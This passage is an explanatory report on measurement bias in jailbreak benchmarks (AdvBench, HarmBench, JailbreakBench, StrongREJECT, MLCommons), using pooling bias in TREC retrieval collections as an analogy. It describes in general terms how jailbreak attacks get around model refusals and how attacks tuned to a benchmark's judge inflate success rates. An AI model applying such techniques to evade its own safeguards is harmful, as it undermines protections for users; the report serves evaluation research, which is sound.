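# Do shared red-teaming benchmarks favor the attacks and defenses they were built from?

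## What a red-teaming benchmark contains and how it can be biased

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a bomb or a fraud. Much of the red teaming of language models tries to get around these refusals. A jailbreak attack changes a prompt so that a model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might wrap the request in role-play, encode it, or append a string of characters that a search program has found to work.

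A red-teaming benchmark is a shared test for attacks on AI models and for the defenses against them. Its builders fix a list of harmful requests and a way of scoring the answers so that different research groups can compare results. Jailbreak benchmarks also support deployment decisions, risk management and emerging governance requirements, according to Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. But the builders have to start from the attacks, models and scoring tools they have, and a method that resembles those may get a different score from an equally good method that does not.

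### From request to score

An evaluation starts from the request set, a fixed list of harmful requests. The attack turns each request into a new prompt. The target model answers the prompt, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or another language model following written instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successes.

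Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this in symbols. Take a request P, an attack τ that rewrites it, a target model L, and a judge J that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one attempt at each of n requests,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

The original request appears twice because the judge has to compare the answer with what the attacker wanted.

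Papers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that are broken, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an attack makes 5 attempts at each of 10 requests, and the judge counts 8 successes, 5 on one request and 1 on each of three others. The ASR per attempt is 8/50, or 16%. The ASR per request, counting a request as broken if any attempt worked, is 4/10, or 40%.

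The gap grows with more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a comparison published by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, 50 times each with no attack. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the study that supplied the requests had reached 88% on that model. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but such a small improvement over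 plain repetition is weak evidence that the attack itself is effective.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that false positives benefit an attack that makes many attempts, since a false positive on any attempt counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that never works would be counted as successful on about 39% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

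### Why researchers wanted shared benchmarks

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, the first widely used request set, to test an automatic search for attack strings. The main part of AdvBench is a list of about 500 harmful instructions that a language model without safety training wrote from the researchers' examples. The paper also reports both kinds of ASR. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the best single string worked on 34.5% of requests, and at least one of several strings worked on 46.9%.

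Other groups soon had their own request sets and judges, and nobody could tell which attack was strongest. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the methods compared. Under the simple phrase-matching judges used at the time, changing the maximum length of the target model's answers could change ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench introduced a set of 510 requests and a standard procedure, and tested 18 attacks and 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) criticized existing work for computing success rates "in incomparable ways" and offered 100 requests, a fixed judge, a public leaderboard and an archive of attack prompts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributed exaggerated claims of success to the lack of a standard benchmark. StrongREJECT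 pairs 313 requests with a judge that grades how specific and convincing an answer is, so a vague or incoherent answer scores low even if it contains no refusal.

The newest of the group is the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 of October 2026, from an industry consortium. It has 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. Maple and colleagues put each request to eight open-weight models, both with and without an attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, and they call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

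All five use a fixed list of known harms, and four of them score each answer only as a success or failure. Both features are common in AI safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks their builders had defined in advance, while 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail.

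Attacks are much easier to compare when a shared benchmark scores them on the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, than when they are scored in separate papers. But the benchmark's choice of requests, attempt limit and judge can still favor one attack over another.

### Errors that more data will not reduce

Some of the error in an ASR is random, because a different sample of requests would have given a slightly different number. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 requests, where the measured ASR is 50% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If one attack scores 50% and another 55% on that many requests, the difference is too small to show that the second is better. Using more requests reduces this error, and four times as many would cut the width of the interval roughly in half.

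Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time, and a larger request set only yields a more precise wrong number. The judge is the easiest place to see it. Let α be the true success rate, the one a perfect judge would find. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is then

expected ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

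In their example, two target models are equally easy to break, with α at 50% for both, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On one model, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an expected ASR of 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. Because the mix of errors differs, a reader of the table would conclude that one model is much safer, even if the test used a million requests.

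A confidence interval covers only chance variation, so it leaves out the judge's mistakes. This is partly why Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by category of harm. Compared with human labels, their judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9%, yet the overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own answers than on the ones people had labeled, perhaps because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to score. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

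In a comparison, the size of a systematic error matters less than whether it affects every method equally. A judge that added ten points to every attack's score would leave the ranking unchanged, but adding ten points only to attacks of a certain kind would bias the ranking in their favor.

### Construction bias

This report uses "construction bias" to mean an error in scores that depends on how much a method resembles the benchmark's contributors. A contributor is any attack, model or judge whose output helped choose or label the benchmark's contents. The jailbreak literature has no settled name for this kind of error. Construction bias can enter a benchmark at four places.

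1. The choice of requests. Souly and colleagues, for example, kept only requests that the latest models from the major providers refused. Those models start with a clean record on the plain requests, because a request they answered never made the list. A model from elsewhere has no such advantage.
2. The choice of attack prompts. Most attacks have variants, and builders who try several and keep the ones that work best are keeping what works best on the models they happened to try, as Maple and colleagues did with three models.
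3. The judge. Builders train or select a judge on sample answers, and those answers come from particular attacks on particular models. JailbreakBench's builders compared six candidate judges on answers to prompts from three attacks. A new attack may draw out answers unlike any of them.
4. The models used to select any of these. One language model can write requests, screen them, generate attack prompts and grade answers, so a single model's quirks can turn up in several parts of a benchmark that look independent.

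A method's score may rise or fall because it resembles a method that contributed to the benchmark. An attack scores higher if its designers tuned it to the benchmark's judge or a similar one, because tuning selects for responses the judge wrongly accepts as well as for real successes. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that scored an attack on the same measure it had optimized. Chao and colleagues bar methods submitted to JailbreakBench from using its judge.

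A target model scores worse if the prompts were chosen partly because it failed on them. Maple and colleagues consider this an "unfair disadvantage" and exclude such models from testing, but they missed one. After the runs, they discovered that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, had generated the prompts for one attack and had also been among the three models they used to choose attack variants. They kept its score, warned that its Resilience Gap may be too large, and calculated that dropping the one attack would not change its grade. That calculation doesn't cover the other attacks, whose variants they also chose using this model.

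In both cases the bias raises ASR, which makes the attack look stronger and the model look weaker than they are. The bias therefore helps entries in a ranking of attacks but hurts those in a ranking of models.

Bias can also lower ASR. Many attacks push the target model to begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement, which the request sets commonly supply. Beyer and colleagues note that a model that would naturally agree in other words is harder to push, so it appears more robust than it is. This bias favors models unlike those the builders had in mind. Because a method can resemble the contributors in some respects and differ from them in others, researchers can't tell from its score alone which way the net error runs or whether it is big enough to matter, and have to test for it.

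### What to ask of a benchmark table

A reader who wants to know whether a ranking can be trusted should first check that every row used the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge, and that the gaps are larger than luck would produce. After that come the questions about construction bias:

1. Did the method take part in building the benchmark, or did it arrive later? Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have asked this of their own shared tests since the 1990s, because their assessors read only the documents that participating systems had ranked near the top.
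2. Is the method of a kind that did not exist when the benchmark was new?
3. Which models and attacks shaped the requests, the attack prompts and the judge?
4. Does the judge make the same mistakes equally often for every attack in the table?
5. Does any attack use the benchmark's judge, or a model that helped to build the benchmark, in its own search?
6. Would the ranking survive if the builders had left out one family of attacks?
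7. Has the defense faced attacks that the benchmark does not contain?
8. Which attacks has nobody studied because no benchmark would reward them?
9. What have the builders done to give a new method a fair score?

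## How information retrieval discovered and measured pooling bias

Researchers in information retrieval compare search systems on test collections. A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics, and relevance judgments, which record the documents a human assessor found relevant to each topic. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. These lists together are called a run, and a program scores the run by looking up each document in the judgments.

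Assessors don't have to read more documents to score a new system, so a whole field can use one collection for years. But a later system may return relevant documents that no assessor read, and the scoring program will count them as irrelevant.

### From Cranfield to TREC

The method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, who ran two projects between 1958 and 1966. In Cranfield 1, experts indexed 18,000 papers under four schemes and searched them with 1,200 questions. Each question came from a particular paper, and a search succeeded if it retrieved that paper. Critics objected that the questions might be unrealistic and that retrieving one known paper is a poor test of a search (Robertson, 2008, *On the history of evaluation in IR*).

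Cranfield 2 used only 1,400 documents, and Cleverdon set out to find every relevant one. He asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the question behind their work and to rate the papers they had cited. His students then checked every document against every question and sent the researchers anything that looked relevant, according to *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010). People argued about how close Cleverdon came. If he found them all, the collection was fair to any system, past or future, because no relevant document was missing from the judgments.

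Few collections of realistic size can have complete judgments. By the mid-1970s, commercial services were searching hundreds of thousands of documents, while researchers were still testing on a few thousand. One widely used collection from 1999 has 528,155 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would take about 26 million decisions. One assessor making two decisions a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 27,500 working days.

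Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023) point out in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* that judging a random sample doesn't help much because relevant documents are so rare. Assessors found roughly 100 relevant documents per topic in the 1999 collection. If they had read 1,700 random documents per topic, they could have expected to find one of those 100 for about one topic in three.

In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen suggested a method they called pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that a range of independent searches had found. Pooling required many different search systems, and for years nobody had a cheap way to get them. Donna Harman and her colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found one with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992. They gave research groups documents and topics for little or nothing,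 and the groups sent back their search results in return for a score and a place at the conference.

### How pooling works

A round of TREC's main search task went like this:

1. NIST sends every group the same documents and 50 new topics.
2. Each group runs its system and returns up to 1,000 ranked documents per topic.
3. NIST takes the top documents from each run, usually the top 100, merges them and removes duplicates. The result is the pool for that topic.
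4. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not. NIST sorts the documents by identification number, so the assessor can't see how highly any system ranked them.
5. The scoring program treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

TREC-8, the 1999 round, received 129 runs for this task. NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of them, and assessors made 86,830 judgments, an average of 1,736 per topic. The 71 runs had 7,100 entries per topic in total, so most entries repeated documents from other runs.

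Step 5 rests on an assumption known to be false. Soboroff, a NIST researcher who built many of these collections, writes in his survey *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (2010), "Clearly it is not true." The defense is that researchers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, and that missing documents should affect every system's score about equally if the pools are deep enough and the systems behind them varied enough.

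Ellen Voorhees, who worked on TREC at NIST, calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not (*Building Reusable Test Collections*, 2020). Pooling bias is a failure of reusability, because a new system gets no credit for relevant documents that assessors never judged because no pooled system contributed them.

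### A newcomer's score

The simplest score is precision at k, the share of the top k documents that are relevant:

P(k) = (relevant documents in the top k) / k

Suppose six documents, r1 to r6, are relevant to a topic. The pool used to build the collection consists of the top five documents from each of systems A and B. System C is introduced a year later.

| System | Relevant documents in its top five | True P(5) | P(5) from the pool |
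|---|---|---|---|
| A | r1, r2, r3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | r2, r3, r4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | r1, r2, r5, r6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The assessor has read r1 to r4 but not r5 or r6, so the program counts r5 and r6 as failures. C comes last even though it is the best of the three systems. If C had joined in time, r5 and r6 would have been in the pool and C would have scored 0.8.

TREC's main score is mean average precision (MAP), which also takes account of how many relevant documents a system missed. To compute the average precision for one topic, go down the ranked list and note the precision at each relevant document. Add these numbers up and divide by R, the number of relevant documents that exist for the topic:

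AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

Here rel(k) is 1 if the document at rank k is relevant and 0 if it isn't. MAP is the average of AP over all topics.

Incomplete judgments distort AP in two ways. Suppose each of the three systems ranks its relevant documents first, in the order shown. With complete judgments, R is 6, so A scores 3/6, or 0.50, and C scores 4/6, or 0.67. The pool contains only four relevant documents, so R falls to 4. A now scores 3/4, or 0.75, and C scores 2/4, or 0.50. C loses credit for the two relevant documents outside the pool, while A gains because those documents, which it missed, no longer count toward R.

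### Zobel's test

Harman had checked early on how many relevant documents the pools missed by having assessors also judge documents ranked 101 to 200. They found 11% more relevant documents in a sample from TREC-2 and 21% more in TREC-3, which she considered acceptable.

The computer scientist Justin Zobel fitted a curve to the number of relevant documents found at each pool depth and extended it past the depth TREC had judged. By Sanderson's account, the curve implied that judging down to rank 500 would at least double the number of relevant documents found in the first 100 ranks. A new system might return mostly these unfound documents and get a very unfair score.

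Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested whether this would happen by treating each old system as if it were new. He took a run that had contributed to the pool, deleted the relevant documents that only this run had supplied, and scored it again. The scores barely changed. He concluded that the relative performance of systems appeared reliable, but that recall, the share of all relevant documents a system returns, was overestimated. In the toy example, A returns three of six relevant documents but is scored as if it had returned three of four.

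Both conclusions can hold if the missing documents are spread evenly across the systems. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees summarizes Zobel's evidence as showing that they were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. She concludes that bias is much worse than incompleteness, and that a small, fair set of judgments is always preferable to a larger one that may be biased.

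### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel's check became a standard one, under the name of the leave-out-uniques test. Later users made it stricter by leaving out a whole research group at a time. Groups often submit several versions of one system, and if only one version goes, its siblings keep nearly all its documents in the pool. The procedure is:

1. Choose a group that contributed to the pool.
2. List its unique relevant documents, meaning those that no other group contributed.
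3. Remove these documents from the judgments, so that they count as not relevant.
4. Score the group's runs with the full judgments and again with the reduced ones, and record the percentage drop.
5. Do the same for every other group, and report the average and the largest drop.

Researchers can also rescore all the runs and measure how much the ranking changes, usually with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of runs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Voorhees also reports the largest number of places that any run falls, because tau can be close to 1 even when one run falls a long way.

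In the toy example, A's unique document is r1 and B's is r4. Without its unique document, either system's score drops from 0.6 to 0.4, a loss of a third. A researcher could therefore tell, before C existed, that the collection was unreliable for evaluating new systems.

The published averages for real collections are mostly far smaller:

| Collection | Average drop |
|---|---|
| TREC-3, main search task | 2.2% |
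| TREC-5, main search task | 0.5% |
| TREC-8, main search task | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web pages | 1.1% |
| TREC-8, cross-language search | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001, cross-language search | 8.0% |

The table comes mostly from *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007). The TREC-3 and TREC-5 figures are Zobel's, and they aren't strictly comparable with the rest because he left out single runs and used an older form of average precision. According to the 2007 paper, the field accepted drops of a percent or two because scores change by about as much with different assessors or a different subset of topics. Researchers therefore treated drops of that size as noise and considered the collections reusable.

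That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a change of assessor mostly shifts all systems' scores together, whereas the loss of unique documents lowers only the newcomer's. When Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 runs under three independent sets of judgments, the scores changed but the rankings agreed closely. The average also hides some large losses. In TREC-8, the average loss was 0.8%, but one manual run, in which a person had helped with the searching, lost 9.9%. The largest loss for a fully automatic system was 3.85%. Percentages can also make a trivial loss look large, as when a very poor system's MAP falls by half, from 0.002 to 0.001.

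The 8.0% figure is for a collection of Arabic documents, the first large one of its kind. Soboroff reports that 9 of its 28 runs lost more than 10% of their MAP. For 7 of the 25 topics, more than half of the relevant documents came from a single group. The organizers said this was mainly because only ten groups took part and their methods differed a lot.

A year later nine groups returned for a new Arabic collection, and only one run lost more than 5%. The systems had matured by then, but the organizers had also handed out shared tools, including translation dictionaries and a program that reduced Arabic words to their stems. Soboroff suggests that these tools may have made the groups' results more alike. If so, part of the improvement came from the groups retrieving the same documents, which lowers the measured drop without making the collection fairer to an outsider.

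### The run that did not fit

The best evidence of serious pooling bias comes from a collection that NIST expected to be good. In 2005, two TREC tasks used the same 50 topics and the same collection, AQUAINT, which held 1,033,461 news stories. Earlier systems had done poorly on these topics, which already had judgments for an older collection, Disks 4 and 5, about half the size of AQUAINT.

NIST pooled 50 runs. They were more varied than usual, and many involved human help, which had produced good pools in the past. Because the runs returned so many different documents, the assessors could judge only the top 55 from each run instead of the usual 100. Experiments on older collections had suggested that a depth of 50 did little harm.

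One of the runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research, later the first author of the paper on it. Most systems started from the words of the topic, but Buckley's started from the documents that assessors had marked relevant on Disks 4 and 5. For each topic, it took the 250 terms that occurred most often in those documents and adjusted their weights until the query worked as well as possible on the old collection. The queries had a MAP of 0.90 on that collection and 0.266 on AQUAINT, which was a little above the median.

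The researchers were surprised by how many relevant documents this run alone had found. It put 2,750 documents into the pools (55 for each of 50 topics), and about 405 of these were relevant and came from no other run. No run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher ratio. Earlier runs with many unique documents tended to be among the best in their year, and most were manual, with a person weeding out bad results. This run was average, and it was automatic apart from its use of the old judgments.

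Without its unique documents, the run's MAP falls from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of nearly a quarter. Buckley would have got that lower score if he had built the same system a year later. The next largest loss was 12%, for a manual run from the University of Maryland that was also the best of the year, and no other run lost more than 8%. The average loss over the collection was 3.2%, which would have been too small to cause concern.

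### Why the pools filled up with one kind of document

The unique documents were spread over most of the topics, so a few odd topics couldn't explain them. Buckley and colleagues compared the relevant documents in the two collections and noticed that those in AQUAINT contained more of the words in the topic titles. They measured this with a statistic they called titlestat. For each word in a topic's title, take the share of the documents that contain it, then average over the words and over the topics. If a title has two words, and 8 of 10 documents contain one and 4 of 10 contain the other, titlestat is (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 0.6. (There is a correction for words so rare that they could not occur in every document.)

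| Set of documents | Titlestat |
|---|---|
| Known relevant documents, Disks 4 and 5 | 0.588 |
| Known relevant documents, AQUAINT | 0.719 |
| Unique relevant documents from sab05ror1 | 0.530 |
| All documents returned by sab05ror1 | 0.388 |
| All documents returned by the other runs, average | 0.600 |

The known relevant documents scored higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics, far too many to be due to chance. AQUAINT also differed in that it held only news, from a later period, and had been judged by different assessors. But the topics were the same, and Buckley and colleagues saw no reason why relevant news stories should have started repeating the title words. They thought it much more likely that the pools had missed many relevant AQUAINT documents with few title words. The 405 documents from sab05ror1 are direct evidence that such documents existed and that 49 other runs had not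 brought them into the pools.

It was reasonable for those systems to rank documents containing the title words high, because such documents are likely to be relevant. Suppose a topic has 40 of them in a small collection. A run that ranks them all first still leaves 15 places for other kinds of relevant document in a pool of depth 55. In a collection twice the size there may be 80, enough to fill all 55 places, so the assessors never see any other kind.

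The ranked lists fit this account. On Disks 4 and 5, both the share of title words and the chance that a document was relevant had dropped steeply before rank 55. On AQUAINT both were still high at that rank, so the cutoff left out many relevant documents further down, which had fewer title words. Larger collections therefore need deeper pools, and the earlier experiments showing that a depth of 50 was enough applied only to smaller collections. The effect was also unrelated to a topic's number of known relevant documents, so choosing topics with few of them would not have prevented it.

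### What the test cannot detect

Buckley and colleagues then looked at two much larger collections that TREC built in 2004 and 2005, each with 25 million web pages. Any given title word appeared in nearly nine in ten of the known relevant documents. The share of title words stayed near 0.8 even at rank 100, about where the pools were cut off. In the two pools, 18% and 23% of the documents were relevant, compared with about 6% in most of the older collections, which suggested that many more relevant documents lay below the cutoff.

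Yet on the 2005 collection the leave-out-uniques test gave an average drop of 3.9%, lower than for the cross-language collections. (The 2004 average was 9.6%, but scores that year were so low that small changes produced large percentage drops.) The organizers had required runs that used only the topic title, and many groups were working on speed rather than new ways to search. The systems shared the judgments' bias, so leaving one out made little difference.

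In the toy example, the test would miss the bias entirely if B had returned r1, r2 and r3, exactly like A. Neither system would have a unique document, so the measured drop would be zero. But r5 and r6 would still be missing from the judgments, and C would still score 0.4 when it should score 0.8. The test estimates how a newcomer would fare only if the newcomer differs from the contributors about as much as they differ from one another. A large drop is good evidence that a collection is unreliable for scoring outside systems, but a small drop can mean either that the judgments are nearly complete or that every contributor missed the same relevant documents. Testing a jailbreak benchmark by leaving out one attack at a time has the same problem.

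Telling these cases apart requires searching the collection with a different method. Buckley and colleagues did this for a collection of 250,000 web pages from TREC-8. Its titlestat was 0.850, against 0.688 for news stories on the same topics, which suggested a biased pool. They built a run in the same way as sab05ror1 and had an assessor read the first 15 unjudged documents it returned for each topic. The assessor found fewer than one new relevant document per topic on average. This means the collection was probably close to complete, and the high titlestat probably reflected the nature of web pages more than a flaw in the pool. For the 25-million-page collections, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of bias is circumstantial, because no submitted run was different enough to expose the bias directly.

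Sanderson doubted that the problem was widespread. In 2010 he knew of only one run, sab05ror1, that would have scored badly if it had been left out of the pool, and he thought studies had largely shown that worries about pooling were unfounded. But he conceded that few researchers check whether a collection has treated a new system unfairly. This matters because the standard test misses the bias when all the contributors to the pool are alike, and runs as unusual as Buckley's are rare.

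The limited assessment budgets that caused the earlier problem can still leave relevant documents unfound. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, published in 2025, reports that the number of relevant documents grew when the organizers enlarged their collection in 2021, and that NIST's assessors used up their budget before finding a reasonably complete set.

A greedy method stretches a limited judging budget by having assessors keep reading from whichever run has been supplying the most relevant documents. Voorhees tried this with about 300 judgments per topic. On one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents the assessors would have found. When she ranked systems by precision at 10, one system fell 11 places from its rank under the full judgments, while no system fell more than one place under a sampling method with the same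 budget. When she ranked them by MAP, the largest fall was 2 places with the greedy method and 7 with sampling. Finding more relevant documents does not by itself make a collection fairer, and Voorhees says nobody knows how to prove a set of judgments unbiased.

### Which comparisons survive

A biased collection can still support some conclusions. Buckley and colleagues saw no sign that comparisons between two pooled systems were unfair. If an unpooled system beats a pooled one, that result also stands, because missing judgments can only count against the unpooled system. Comparisons between two unpooled systems are less safe, and the error has no known limit.

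In jailbreak benchmarks, judges score every answer, so a new attack can gain from false positives as well as lose from false negatives. Its win may therefore be as wrong as a loss, and lacks the protection that a new system's win has in pooled retrieval tests.

When a system that did not contribute to the pool scores worse than those that did, the result is doubtful. Buckley and colleagues gave the example of a system that searches for concepts instead of particular words. It might return many relevant documents that lack the words in the topic's title and get no credit for them. They advised researchers who suspected this problem to use another collection, which became more pressing once neural networks made such systems common.

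## What happened when new kinds of search system met old test collections

Most older test collections come from a time when search systems worked by matching words. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words and a correction for the document's length. Neural search systems learn from large numbers of queries paired with relevant passages, and can rank a document highly even if it shares few words with the query. They resemble the concept-based system that Buckley and colleagues feared old judgments would underrate. Researchers have since tested whether several collections underrate neural systems, and the results depend heavily on the collection.

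### Pools built from keyword systems alone

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated using an old collection to evaluate new systems. They used data from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which had received both neural and non-neural runs for 43 queries. The document task had 27 neural runs and 11 non-neural runs, and the passage task had 26 and 11.

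They picked about half of the keyword runs at random, keeping each group's runs together, and retained only the judgments for documents in those runs' top ten results. Then they scored all the other runs with these judgments and compared the ranking with the one from the full judgments. They averaged the results over ten random splits and repeated the process with pools built from half of the neural runs.

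The track's main score was nDCG@10. Each of the first ten documents earns credit according to how relevant it is, with less credit further down the list:

DCG@10 = Σ gain(k) / log₂(k + 1), for k from 1 to 10

Dividing by the highest total that any ranking could reach gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. An unjudged document earns nothing. Ranked by this score, the runs outside the pool had the following tau with the full ranking:

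| Task | Pool built from | Keyword runs | Neural runs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Keyword runs | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Documents | Neural runs | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Passages | Keyword runs | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages | Neural runs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.57 means that about 21% of pairs came out in the wrong order. The results were worse for reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. On that measure, keyword pools ranked the neural runs about as well as chance, with a tau of −0.12 for documents and 0.004 for passages. A single missing judgment can sharply lower a query's score. If the top document is relevant but unjudged, and the first document judged relevant is at rank 4, the score drops from 1 to 0.25.

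The keyword pools were also smaller, built from half of the 11 keyword runs (five or six), while the neural pools were built from half of the neural runs (about 13). The keyword pools ranked even other keyword runs no better than the neural pools did, and mostly worse, so some of their poor performance probably came from having too few runs. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, and more varied ones, might have helped. But pool size doesn't easily explain why the same keyword pools ranked keyword runs so much better than neural ones. The neural runs weren't too close to tell apart either, because the neural pools ranked them well.

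The full collection, to which both kinds of run contributed, looks much more reliable. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) reports that the ranking of systems was generally stable across ten simulated alternative sets of judgments.

### Adding the missing judgments

A simulation can only remove existing judgments. To find out whether a real collection is unfair, someone has to read the unjudged documents that the new systems returned.

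*BEIR* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of 18 search datasets, describes such a check on TREC-COVID, a collection about the pandemic. Many teams had contributed to its pool. The researchers judged every previously unjudged document in the tested systems' top ten results, 980 query-document pairs in all, without knowing which system had returned which document.

| System | Top ten unjudged | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
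|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| docT5query (keyword search on expanded documents) | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| ColBERT (neural) | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| ANCE (neural) | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B (neural) | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| BM25 with neural reranking | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

Under the original judgments, ANCE was just behind BM25 and well behind docT5query, but under the new ones it beat both. The collection had given the wrong winner despite having many contributors, presumably because most of them found similar documents. The reranker hardly gained from the new judgments. It only reorders the first 100 documents that BM25 returns, so few of its results were outside the pool even though it is neural.

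The table also shows that the share of unjudged documents is a warning sign of bias but doesn't measure its size. TAS-B had more than twice as many unjudged documents as ANCE but gained slightly less, and it still scored below BM25. The gains themselves are somewhat uncertain because different people made the old and new judgments. If the new judges were more lenient, systems with more unjudged documents would benefit most, even with the names of the systems hidden.

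Touché 2020, another dataset in the same benchmark, seemed an even clearer case of unfairness. It tests how well systems find arguments on controversial questions, and BM25 kept beating newer neural models on it. The organizers had pooled only the top five results from 12 runs for judging. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) found that more than half of the top ten results from every system they tested, including BM25, were unjudged.

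Researchers removed very short documents from one test collection and paid annotators to judge 1,064 more documents. About 78% of these were relevant, compared with 42% of the documents in the original judgments. With the new judgments added, BM25's score on the cleaned collection rose from 0.467 to 0.785, and the best neural model's rose from 0.362 to 0.718, so BM25 still led but by a smaller margin. Among the neural models, DRAGON+ overtook CITADEL+ and TAS-B overtook SPLADEv2.

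The missing judgments had therefore exaggerated the neural models' loss but had not caused it. Thakur and colleagues traced much of the remaining gap to a real weakness. Many neural models ranked documents highly because the title matched the question, even when the body was a single word such as "Pass".

### TREC-8 after two decades

The most thorough test of an old collection showed that it could reliably evaluate modern neural systems. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) ran three neural systems of different types and two versions of BM25 on the TREC-8 collection of 1999. They then pooled the top 50 documents from each of these five runs and from each of 52 of the 1999 runs that had not contributed to the original pool.

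This produced 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. TREC assessors first looked at the old judgments to see what the original assessor had counted as relevant, then judged the new documents without knowing where they came from. They found only 158 relevant documents, or about 4%, and none for 18 of the 50 topics.

The ranking of all 134 runs barely changed, with a tau of 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision at 10. But tau is a weak test here because only about 400 of the 8,911 pairs of runs include a neural run. One neural run could fall 30 places and tau would still be above 0.99. The neural runs' individual ranks are better evidence, and by MAP they moved only from 52nd, 85th and 96th to 51st, 84th and 96th.

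Results on individual topics varied more. On one topic, a neural run climbed 53 places, but its average precision rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0188. Most automatic systems had done so badly on that topic that a tiny gain could move a run up many places.

The neural runs were not strong. Their developers had trained them on another collection, and two of the three did worse than plain BM25. A better system might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because such a system would have to find many of these documents, on many topics, and rank them above most of the known ones. A run also doesn't have to be good to expose a biased pool, which supports their view. The run that exposed the bias in AQUAINT was only slightly above the median.

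### What keeps a collection reusable

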